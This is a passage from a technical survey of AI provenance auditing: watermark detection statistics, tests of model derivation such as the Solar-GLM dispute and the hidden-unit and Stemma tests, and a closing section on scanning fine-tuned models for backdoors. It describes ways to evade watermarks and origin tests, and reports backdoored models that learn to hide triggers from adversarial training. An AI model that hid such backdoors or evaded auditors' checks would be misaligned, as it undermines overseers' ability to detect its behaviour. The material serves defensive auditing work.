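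Extra length also helps only if the extra text is marked. A 200-token marked passage has an expected z of 7.1 when tested alone, but 2.2 when the examiner tests it together with 1,800 tokens of surrounding human writing.

The assumed 75% is reasonable for ordinary prose. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test on unedited 200-token texts, about 80% of tokens were green, and 98.4% of the texts had z-scores above 4. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as memorised text, where the bonus could change few of the model's token choices.

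### A forensic test on very short texts

In July 2026, Tamim and Khan asked whether watermark results would be good enough for a court. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* tests KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text. Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text. Google's SynthID-Text runs a tournament between candidate tokens and uses the key's random numbers to pick the winners. Tamim and Khan used a public implementation of SynthID-Text, not Google's production system. They wrote 15 prompts per method and generated two texts from each prompt.

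| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any change | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that escaped detection | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Tamim and Khan conclude that the configurations they tested do not meet the standard courts require. That is fair for those configurations, but the texts were only 50 tokens long. KGW and Unigram used a z-score cutoff of 4, which at that length requires at least 40 green tokens if half the vocabulary is green. If a watermark gives each token a 75% chance of being green, the expected z-score is only 3.5, and about 74% of texts would miss the cutoff. KGW's 70% miss rate is therefore about what one would expect from a working watermark in texts this short.

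The short texts also make the paraphrase result hard to interpret. A text that barely reaches 40 green tokens will fail after losing one. Tamim and Khan also rewrote each text many times, so all 100 KGW paraphrases came from the nine texts that the detector had originally caught. If each original counts as one independent case, nine losses out of nine are compatible with a true survival rate as high as 28%. Unigram had only five originals.

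The models were also small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model generated the KGW and Unigram texts and did all the paraphrasing, and a 9-billion-parameter model generated the SynthID texts. Tamim and Khan acknowledge the limits on text length, sample size and model size, and say a stronger paraphraser would probably have produced worse results.

The false positives for SynthID, which included a standard typing-test sentence, are consistent with the coin-toss argument. The detector compared an average score with a fixed cutoff instead of calculating a p-value that accounts for the text's length, and chance moves an average more in a short text than in a long one.

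Tamim and Khan also scored each method on twelve criteria, such as repeatability and documentation. Unigram got 40 of 60 points, just enough to count as "conditionally" ready for forensic use, although it missed more marked texts than either of the other methods. They present this result as a warning about scorecards.

### What larger studies measured

A broader comparison gives a less bleak picture. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, tested ten watermarks against twelve kinds of change. Their main results come from a 14-billion-parameter model writing conclusions to academic papers, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. The table gives the share of marked texts detected:

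| Watermark | Unchanged | Lighter paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

All three watermarks worked almost perfectly before any change, so the high initial miss rates in Tamim and Khan's study are not typical. But KGW and SynthID lost about half their detections after the heavier paraphrase. Dilution also reduced detection sharply. The detector caught KGW 83% of the time when a single marked passage made up 25% of a longer text, but never when it made up 10%.

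Unigram probably held up better because its green list does not depend on previous tokens, so changing one word leaves the signal in its neighbours intact. But a fixed list also makes a common word green or red everywhere, so repeated uses of that word are not independent evidence of a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues excluded this design from their experiments because it broke the statistical assumptions in practice and often produced degenerate text. A high detection rate after paraphrase is less useful if the auditor can't trust the p-value.

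Results also vary between models and paraphrasers. Tamim and Khan cite other figures from Liang and colleagues' study, in which KGW's detection rate under the same change was 85.8% on one model and 33.4% on another. A stronger paraphraser reduced every method's detection rate to below 30%. The rates in the table therefore generalize no better than the fingerprint results in the previous section.

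More recent tests also show large drops in detection. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* was still detectable in 34.9% of paraphrased texts from one model and 57.0% from another. In a simulation in *Watermarking* (2026), the detector found support for a watermark in 87.7% of marked documents with no substitutions, but in only 3.3% when substitutions reached 40%. It wrongly attributed at most 1.7% of unmarked documents, against a target of 1%. The detector could also return no conclusion, and it did so for most of the marked documents it missed instead of reporting evidence of no watermark.

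### Estimating a share of a collection

An auditor may want to know what share of a collection, such as the submissions to a conference, came from one provider's model. Counting flagged documents does not answer this, because the count includes false positives and leaves out watermarked documents that were heavily edited. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) shows what the auditor can still conclude when every document may have been edited by an unknown amount.

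Suppose 15% of the documents have p-values of 0.05 or less. If the collection were entirely unmarked, about 5% would. Let π be the share that came from the watermarked model, and let h be the fraction of those documents with p-values this low. Then

0.15 = 0.05(1 − π) + hπ, so π = 0.10 / (h − 0.05)

If every marked document has a low p-value, h is 1 and π is about 0.11, the smallest share that fits the data. If editing has weakened the signal, h is lower and π must be higher. At h = 0.15, π is 1, so the whole collection could have come from the model, with most of it edited so heavily that it now looks human.

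The values of π compatible with the data and the stated assumptions range from 0.11 to 1, and this range is called the identified set. More documents would reduce the sampling error but would not bring the upper end below 1. Ye proves the general version of this result, which uses the whole distribution of p-values instead of a single cutoff.

### Assumptions that lower the upper bound

To get an upper end below 1, the auditor has to assume that marked documents keep some minimum detectability. Ye derives that minimum from three limits.

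An auditor can assume a minimum retention, such as 0.3, and a cap on the model's confidence, because a watermark can only influence a choice between plausible words. For 200 scored tokens, a retention of at least 0.3 and a top-token probability of at most 80%, Ye calculates that at least 36.8% of documents with a green-list watermark will have p-values of 0.05 or less. Putting 0.368 into the formula above for h lowers the largest possible share from 1 to about 0.31. If the model can be up to 90% confident, the minimum falls to 23.6% and the largest possible share rises to about 0.54. This difference comes entirely from the auditor's assumption about the model, since the data are the same in both cases.

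The third limit is on substitutions, where an editor replaces a word but leaves the words before it intact. A substitution can push the watermark signal below the level of human text. Ye's clearest example is another watermark, Gumbel-max, which gives each candidate token a secret random number and favours tokens with high numbers. At a substituted position, the key still produces the same numbers that led the model to choose the original word. The model didn't choose the replacement, so the replacement's number tends to be lower than a typical word's in human text. In the green-list example with the 80% cap, the upper end returns to 1 once the auditor allows substitutions at about 13% of positions.

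Ye tested the method on real text from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each collection had 2,000 documents, exactly 400 of which were marked and randomly edited, so the true share was 20%. The auditor assumed a retention of at least 0.3, a cap of 80% and no substitutions. The method combined twelve p-value cutoffs and added a margin for sampling error. The average interval was about 14% to 38%, and the interval contained the true share in every trial. An auditor could use it to rule out that half the documents came from the model, but could not tell a share of 20% from one of 35%.

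The lower end of the interval relies only on correct p-values for unmarked text. The upper end also relies on the three limits, which the auditor cannot estimate from the collection. A wrong limit can put the upper end well below the true share. In one simulation, the true share was 0.2, and the model gave its top token a probability of 90% with only one alternative, as might happen in code or templates. When the top token's probability was assumed to be at most 80%, the upper end averaged 0.114, and the interval missed the true share in all 100 runs.

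In real text, 10% to 19% of scored positions had a top probability above 90%, so the cap often fails for individual tokens. Ye therefore relies on a weaker condition, that marked documents as a group produce low p-values at least as often as the calculated minimum. The randomly edited documents met this condition in almost every case, but documents with a green-list watermark failed it after another language model paraphrased them. In one group of 157, the share with low p-values was up to 18 percentage points below the minimum.

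Even so, the intervals for paraphrased collections contained the true share, because at 2,000 documents the margin for sampling error was wide enough to hide the violation. Ye does not treat this result as evidence that the method handles paraphrase.

Ye recommends reporting the interval's upper end under a range of assumptions. This seems right, because a single interval wouldn't show how much the result depends on those assumptions. In a simulation with 200-token documents and a retention of at least 0.3, the average upper end was 0.395 with an assumed cap of 95%, 0.291 with a cap of 90%, and 0.245 with a cap of 80%. The lower end stayed near 0.19.

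None of this protects against deliberate evasion or forgery. Paraphrasing to avoid detection can make the upper end too low, and forging watermarked text can make the lower end too high. The experiments used base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Ye notes that models with that training write more predictable text, so their watermarks are harder to detect.

### Why a small error matters more in a large collection

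Even the lower end can be too high if unmarked documents have slightly too many low p-values. Ye simulated the opposite error, slightly too few low p-values, which makes the upper end too low. At its largest, this error was 0.01, so that 49% of unmarked documents had p-values of 0.5 or less instead of 50%.

Whether such an error matters depends on the margin that the method allows for sampling error. For N documents of similar length, twelve cutoffs and 95% confidence, the margin on the share of documents below a cutoff is

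√(ln(480) / 2N)

The interval's margin is 0.039 for 2,000 documents and 0.006 for 100,000, so an error of 0.01 fits within the first but exceeds the second. At 2,000 documents, the interval still contained the true share in at least 99.5% of simulated trials. At 100,000, the narrower interval contained it in 26% of trials when the true share was 0.2 and in none of 50 when it was 0.05.

An error of this size is realistic. Ye scored 12,000 human-written documents for each of the four pairings of model and watermark, using three different keys for two of the pairings, and found no clear sign that the p-values were wrong. But the largest deviation at the cutoffs was 0.011, so Ye could not rule out an error of 0.01. In an earlier analysis of a different batch of 4,000 human-written documents, intervals for one watermark contained the true value only 72% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the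 new documents with the same key. Ye could not tell whether chance or a difference between the batches caused the earlier failure.

The auditor can measure the distribution on a separate sample of human documents scored with the same key, instead of relying on the theoretical one. In the simulations, this restored coverage in every case but widened the intervals. With 100,000 documents, a true share of 0.05 and no error in the p-values, the average interval was [0.034, 0.061] using the theoretical distribution, [0.022, 0.074] using a reference sample of 40,000 human documents, and [0.004, 0.095] using a sample of 4,000.

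The reference sample also has to resemble the unmarked documents in the collection, so web articles could be a poor reference for a collection that includes computer code.

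## Can a model's origin still be tested after fine-tuning?

In January 2026, the company Sionic AI alleged that Upstage's language model Solar Open 100B was a modified version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The main evidence was a similarity score of 0.99 between some of the two models' weights, on a scale where identical weights score 1. Sionic AI then reanalysed the evidence and found that an unrelated model also scored 0.99.

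Better tests of origin exist, and some still work after very heavy fine-tuning. They don't rely on the kind of planted fingerprint whose survival depended so much on the fine-tuning recipe. But they detect different things, such as similar answers, the same random starting weights or the same order of training data, and two models can share any of these even if neither is a fine-tune of the other.

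### Why a score of 0.99 was weak evidence

The weights in the dispute belong to normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers passing between parts of a model. Each of these steps in Solar and GLM has 4,096 weights. The weights usually start at 1, and most stay positive during training.

The accusation relied on cosine similarity. To calculate it for two lists of numbers, a and b, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

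cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Suppose one model's weights are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and another's are 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The products of the matching weights add up to 4.00 and the squares of each list add up to 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. The similarity is high only because all the weights are close to 1. Knowing whether a weight in one model is 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't help predict the matching weight in the other.

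Subtracting each list's average before the calculation removes this effect. The lists become −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, and the products of their matching entries add up to 0. This centred score is the Pearson correlation. Without centring, any two uncorrelated lists that each vary around their average by about 10% of that average have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.99.

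Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives both scores for four models. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE separately.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity in the best layer | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
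| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

GLM and Phi score at least 0.99 even though they are unrelated. A fine-tune also scores at least 0.99, so the raw score barely helps distinguish a derived model from an unrelated one. The original analysis did not include a baseline from unrelated models.

Sionic AI also tested whether Solar's layers matched GLM's in a different order. It compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and the centred correlation averaged 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for all other pairs. It also checked whether fine-tuning had changed INTELLECT-3's normalisation weights, because a correlation of 1.00 would not show that the signal survives training if the developer had frozen them. Fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of these weights in the early layers, but only about 0.1% in the deepest ones.

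The reanalysis has some inconsistencies. For example, one table gives an average cosine similarity of 0.95 for Solar and GLM with a standard deviation of 0.0012 across layers, which is too small if one layer reached 0.99. These inconsistencies hardly affect the comparison, because the centred correlations are so far apart (0.01 and 1.00).

The low correlation is evidence against a light fine-tune like INTELLECT-3, but it does not prove that Solar is independent. One known derivative is not enough to estimate a detection rate. The normalisation weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and a developer could reset them without changing anything else. Sionic AI concludes that these weights alone cannot establish whether Solar is independent.

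### Comparing answers with control models

Nikolić and colleagues' output-based test has the baseline that the accusation lacked. It also requires only the ability to prompt the models, not access to their weights.

The auditor gives the suspect model, its supposed parent and several control models the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The auditor then counts how often the supposed parent and each control model choose the same next token as the suspect. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are of little use because nearly every model completes them the same way.

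Suppose the parent matches the suspect on 320 of 1,000 prompts, and the best of ten controls matches it on 260. The average match rate is 0.29, and the test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (0.32 − 0.26) / √(2 × 0.29 × 0.71 / 1,000) ≈ 3.0

If the parent and this control were equally similar to the suspect, a gap at least this large in the parent's favour would occur about 0.16% of the time.

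The auditor repeats the calculation for each of the ten controls, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison passes by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values and requiring the smallest to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The auditor reports derivation only if every comparison passes. In the example, the best control gives the largest p-value, 0.0016, which is below the strictest limit of 0.005, so all ten pass.

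Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the positive results were correct, and the test detected 80% to 90% of the derived models. In the larger of their two benchmarks, they inferred some family relationships from model names or similar weights. Selecting pairs by similar weights favours models that have changed little, so the detection rate for heavily modified models may be lower.

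More prompts would not have helped much, because the test can only pick the most similar model as the parent. That model was the true parent in 93% of cases in one benchmark and 89% in the other.

Those figures come from a version of the test that picks the parent from a list. When the auditor named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all positive results were correct. However, the wrong parents in that experiment were random models. Real disputes usually start because two models already look alike, so false positives are probably more common in them.

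### What the controls can and cannot rule out

The choice of controls strongly affects the results. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% in the benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. A coding model will resemble another coding model more than it resembles four general-purpose ones, so the test can wrongly indicate that one was derived from the other. Conversely, a control that is itself derived from the supposed parent raises the baseline and can hide a real relationship.

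The p-value therefore supports the claim that the suspect is more similar to the parent than to these controls. It accounts only for chance in which prompts the auditor drew. In the earlier false positive for two separately trained Pythia models, the best control matched on only 64.5% of prompts, so the two models were unusually similar, but the similarity came from shared training data.

Using the second Pythia model as a control for other suspects would show how much similarity the data alone can produce. But an auditor can only do this if they know of a model trained on the same data. A DNA analyst has a similar problem when the alternative suspect is a close relative, because population frequencies apply to unrelated people.

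There is also a question about the formula. It treats the two match rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts, when every model received the same ones. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, ignores prompts where both models match the suspect or neither does. If b is the number of prompts where only the parent matches and c the number where only the control does, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c). In the example, the answer depends on how many matches the parent and the control have in common:

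| Prompts where both match | Only the parent matches (b) | Only the control matches (c) | Paired z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 83 | 237 | 177 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 320 | 260 | 2.5 |

The middle row shows the overlap expected if the matches were unrelated, and the two formulas nearly agree there. In practice, some prompts are easier and produce matches for both models, so the usual formula is probably too cautious.

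It may err the other way in a version of the test that selects prompts on which the parent and control models tend to disagree. This selection cut agreement between the most similar pair of models from 64% to 16%, and the test then needs only about a quarter as many prompts to reach the same detection rate. But the parent and a control will then rarely both match the suspect, as in the bottom row. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees do not apply to this version. The example would pass either way, but a borderline result might not. A paired test would avoid the problem without extra queries.

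### An exact test based on hidden units

Comparing models' outputs can give the wrong answer about which models share an origin. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of several models with those of Llama 2. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did. Their test uses the models' weights instead.

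Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate results. Swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the model's outputs, so training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce the units in any order. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order, while a model trained from a different random start has an unrelated one.

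An auditor can test whether two models share an origin by pairing up the units in a layer of each model so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall. If the layer has five units and each pairs with the unit in the same position, the models probably share an origin, because five units can be in 120 orders and an unrelated model would give this result only once in 120 times. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-value can be extremely small. Zhu and colleagues measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, turn that into a p-value for each layer, and combine the p-values.

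The p-value is exact because it relies on randomness that the developer introduced, as with a watermark's secret key or the shuffled training data in the Pythia test. The proof assumes that the developer's starting weights have no preferred order and that training applies the same rule to every unit. It assumes nothing about how the suspect model's owner trained or modified it. The auditor can therefore know the false-positive rate without control models or the owner's cooperation.

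Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. The p-values for the fine-tunes of Llama 2 were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store. One of these fine-tunes, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself.

The test also works on models that share training data, where the output-based test failed. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. The p-values from the two exact versions of the test ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so neither version detected a relationship.

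### When the hidden-unit test fails

The p-value would no longer be exact if the developer had trained units differently depending on their position, for example with a different learning rate for each. Common training methods do not do this.

Missing a real relationship is a bigger risk. Someone who fine-tunes a stolen model can then shuffle its hidden units, which takes almost no compute and leaves every answer unchanged. The exact test would probably miss the relationship after that. It also cannot compare models with different architectures.

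Zhu and colleagues offer a second version for these cases. Many models have two sets of weights feeding into each hidden unit, and shuffling the units requires moving both sets together. The auditor pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings should agree even after a shuffle.

This version comes with no proof that its scores are exact p-values. In tests on 141 unrelated pairs of models, though, the scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and they were close to zero for every related pair. The team then tried to defeat the test by replacing part of a layer in a fine-tuned model with a new part, twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They tried this on each of the 32 layers separately, and the test still found the relationship every time.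 An attacker who made the replacement in all the layers at once might have more success.

Because this version works layer by layer, it can also detect partial copying. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Both companies in the Solar dispute have published their models' weights, so a test like this could be run there, and it would be much more informative than comparing the normalisation weights.

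Even a tiny p-value does not prove that the suspect is a fine-tune of the developer's model. Both could be fine-tunes of a third model, and Zhu and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish these cases. The auditor would need other evidence, such as release dates or training records, to establish which model came first.

Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they were randomly initialised separately, even if one was distilled from the other by training on its outputs. A student model that copies its teacher's answers perfectly would therefore count as independent, and a high p-value would be the correct result. A developer whose licence forbids training on its model's outputs would need another test to show a violation.

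### Testing for the order of the training data

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which gave the p-value of 0.027 for the Pythia fine-tune, checks whether the suspect model predicts passages from late in the developer's training run slightly better than earlier ones. It can work without access to the suspect model's weights.

The effect is small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, because some passages are much easier to predict than others regardless of when the model saw them. The auditor can remove much of this variation by subtracting the scores of an unrelated reference model. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens of training text, the choice of reference made a huge difference:

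| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| A Pythia model trained on nearly the same data in another order | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

All three p-values are valid, because an unrelated reference cannot create a correlation with the training order. But an auditor without a good reference could easily miss a model that came directly from the training run.

The auditor also needs the training data in its original order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. Ideally, the auditor can also see the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage. If the model returns only text, the auditor can have it continue each passage and check whether the next token matches the original. With three million passages and one attempt at each, this text-only test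 gave a p-value of 0.00016 for the open model OLMo-7B. The team estimated that testing one commercial model would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices.

The signal can survive a lot of further training. One OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the part of the run that the team tested for, and a test using 256 million tokens of queries still gave a p-value below 0.0001.

The weaker results may not be significant after correction for multiple tests. The developers trained some Pythia models on up to two passes through the data, reshuffling it between passes, so an auditor can test against the first pass, the second or both together. Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend multiplying the p-value by three to correct for this choice. The fine-tune's p-value of 0.027 was the lowest of its three results, so the corrected value is about 0.08, which many auditors would not treat as significant.

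A low p-value connects the suspect to an order of training data, which different models can share. Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters all correlate with the same training order, with p-values between about 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁸⁴, though none is a fine-tune of another. Since the order is public, somebody could also use it to train a new model from scratch, which would test positive without containing any copied weights. The cost makes this unlikely for a large model, but an auditor should still check whether the suspect's size and architecture fit the supposed parent.

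Unlike the hidden-unit test, this test does not treat a distilled student as independent of the original model's training run. The student learned from that model's outputs, so it could in principle carry a faint trace of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuning, preference training and averaged weights, so their detection rates do not apply to distilled students.

If the auditor has only text from the suspect, another test requires more computation than the one described earlier but far less text than the hundreds of thousands of tokens that one needed. The developer retrains copies of the model on a reshuffled version of the last part of its data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the copies. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, two such copies and 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.001. The p-values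 varied widely between trials and are approximate, unlike those from direct queries. Fine-tuning also weakens this test quickly. In experiments with very small models, the test lost power, even with 32,000 tokens of text, once the suspect's owner had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

### Stemma and the average over many changes

Stemma, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, is another test based on a model's answers. It uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording matter less.

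The developer starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and looks for ones that the source model gets wrong. A question qualifies if the source model gives the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options and an unrelated model usually gives a different answer. Stemma keeps the 40 best questions and tests the suspect model on each one with the options in four different orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's.

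Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers are, because most capable models get the same questions right. DNA analysts give more weight to a shared rare allele than to a shared common one for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues compared a related and an unrelated model with a source model, Qwen-2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, the related model chose the same answer as Qwen 32 times and the unrelated one 21 times. On 40 questions selected by Stemma, the related model matched 39 times and the unrelated one 10 times, about as often as random guessing among four options would.

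Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) at a 1% false-positive rate. Under the same conditions, the output-based test of Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4%. Much of that gap comes from the prompt-format problem described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues used raw prompts for every model, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best of the four rival methods detected 81.6%. When they varied system prompts, sampling settings and other deployment conditions, Stemma's detection rate was 93.5%.

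The overall rate is an average, and counting the models in the benchmark gives the following breakdown of the 98 related pairs:

| Type of suspect | Related pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, including with small added sets of weights | 44 |
| Merged | 14 |
| Quantised | 14 |
| Distilled | 12 |
| Original pretrained or instruction-tuned model | 14 |

Stemma's overall rate of 87.8% doesn't show which kinds of model it missed. It missed 12 pairs, and the rate would be the same if those were all 12 of the benchmark's pairs with a distilled model, or 12 of the 14 with a merged one. The actual misses are probably more evenly spread.

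The benchmark also uses "distilled" in a narrow sense, for suspects that started from the weights of a base model and were then trained on text from a stronger model. It counts them as relatives of the base model. One is a Mistral model trained on outputs from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Finding that it is related to Mistral does not show that Stemma could trace it to DeepSeek.

A match does not show which model descends from the other either. The benchmark counts any two models from the same family as related, even when the suspect is the original pretrained model and the source is its instruction-tuned descendant. A high score is evidence that the models belong to the same family, but the auditor needs other evidence to determine how the two are related.

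The 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven model families, which form 21 combinations, so the false-positive rate is less certain than it would be with 672 independent pairs. Three of the families are versions of Qwen, which makes the test harder and more realistic, but the results could still differ for families outside the benchmark.

An owner could also weaken the signal by training the suspect model on MMLU questions, which are public. This would tend to correct the mistakes that Stemma looks for. Owners might weaken the signal unintentionally, since many developers train on exam-style questions to improve their models. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private or more varied questions to make deliberate evasion harder.

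### What a negative result means for each test

A low p-value is evidence against a claim called the null hypothesis. The tests have different null hypotheses, so a negative result from one may be compatible with a positive result from another.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Null hypothesis | What could explain a negative result besides no relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the supposed parent and controls | The suspect agrees with at least one control as often as with the parent | Heavy fine-tuning, too few prompts, a control related to the parent |
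| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Weights of both models, with the same architecture | The two models' weights are independent | Shuffled hidden units, distillation from a separate random start |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Ordered training data and access to the suspect | The suspect is independent of the training order | Heavy fine-tuning, too few passages, a poor reference model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The source model's probabilities and answers from the suspect | None, since the threshold comes from scores of unrelated pairs | Changed answers, or a type of change that Stemma detects poorly |

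A suspect model's answers may closely match those of its supposed parent even though the exact weight test finds no relationship. In that case, the suspect's owner may have distilled the parent, trained on similar data, or fine-tuned the parent and then shuffled its hidden units. The second version of the weight test should detect the shuffled copy, but not a student model trained from its own random start. If it also finds no relationship, distillation and shared data remain possible, and neither weight test can tell them apart.

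If an output-based test detects 85% of derived models like the suspect and has few false positives, a negative result divides the odds of derivation by about six or seven. An auditor who started at even odds would then put the probability of derivation at about 13%. The exact weight test found all 69 related pairs, so a negative result from it would be much stronger evidence against ordinary fine-tuning. But that result is almost no evidence against derivation if the owner may have shuffled the model's units.

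## What does a clean scan for hidden behaviour show after further training?

Suppose an auditor scans a fine-tuned model for a backdoor and finds nothing. The model may never have had one, or later training may have removed it. The backdoor may also still work, with only the trace that the scan detects having faded. The scan result is the same in all three cases, so the auditor cannot tell from it alone whether the model is safe.

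Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that a backdoor's trigger can be a topic, a long template or a cue in another language, as well as a short phrase like Khilar's. They group many of the behaviours that need no trigger under "safety alignment drift", in which further training makes a model, for example, refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. Ordinary test prompts can reveal drift, but they reveal a backdoor only if one contains the trigger.

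### What later training does to a backdoor

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned backdoored models that use tools, some backdoors disappeared, some survived in part and some survived intact. In other cases the training rerouted the behaviour instead of removing it.

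Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well on similar prompts that lacked the exact trigger, which could give a false impression of safety.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, suggests that backdoors this durable may be harder to plant than the original study implied. The results depended on details such as the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). The replication also describes "backdoor return", in which a backdoor vanished early in further training and came back later. An auditor who tested the model in between would have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

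### Three routes to a hidden behaviour

The simplest way to scan a model for hidden behaviour is to query it and look for suspicious answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a method that feeds each answer back to the model as its next prompt, so that the text would drift towards the data used in fine-tuning. The method found backdoors in five of six models, but only 23 of 120 chains of prompts and answers (19.2%) exposed one, so it needed several starting prompts per model.

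An auditor who has a model's weights can subtract the base model's weights and examine the difference. The weights that produce a backdoor are present whether or not the prompt contains the trigger, so the auditor does not have to guess the trigger. But this method needs the right base model and some clean fine-tunes to show what an ordinary difference looks like.

The auditor can also run both models on ordinary text and compare their activations. This works without the trigger if training on the hidden behaviour also changed how the model processes unrelated text, as such training often does.

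### Two studies that read the weights

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tested this method on fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model. The models wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored ones, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model write code that contacted an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

A script subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, calculated which words the change promoted, and listed them on one page. One backdoored model's page showed that the change promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page with a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Bulut counted a fine-tuned model as flagged if Astra gave a probability above 50% that it did something else relevant to security.

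GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. Its flags on the backdoored models depended on evidence of the backdoor. It flagged none of the 47 after Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows.

A simple script that read the same page also flagged 40 of the 47, but with 26 false positives instead of 7. Its threshold did not work on a larger version of the model, with one billion parameters, where it flagged 17 of 27 clean fine-tunes.

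Bulut trained the clean comparison models with the same settings as the models under review. Auditors often cannot match these settings, and Khilar's study shows how much that can matter. Khilar measures how strongly a weight change acts on each token, then compares each score with that token's scores in clean fine-tunes. The comparison is necessary because fine-tunes of one base model tend to change it in similar ways. Without this comparison, the token scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

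The threshold for detecting a backdoor was the highest score among held-out clean models. The two false positives described earlier came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The original false-positive rate did not predict them because it was measured only on clean models that shared the same training recipe.

After the rescaling that cleared them, the test still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment. Rescaling is a good fix for a known problem. But zero false positives in six models is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 39%, and another training method might affect more than the size of the weight changes.

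Khilar's experiments also show that a scan's result can fail to match a model's behaviour. In one test, Khilar returned all the scanned weights of a backdoored model to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The scan had been detecting a side effect of the backdoor, not the part of the model that made it work. Another model lost its backdoor during retraining on clean data, but its weights still carried a trace of the trigger. A scan can therefore flag a model for a backdoor it no longer has.

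### What a clean scan is worth

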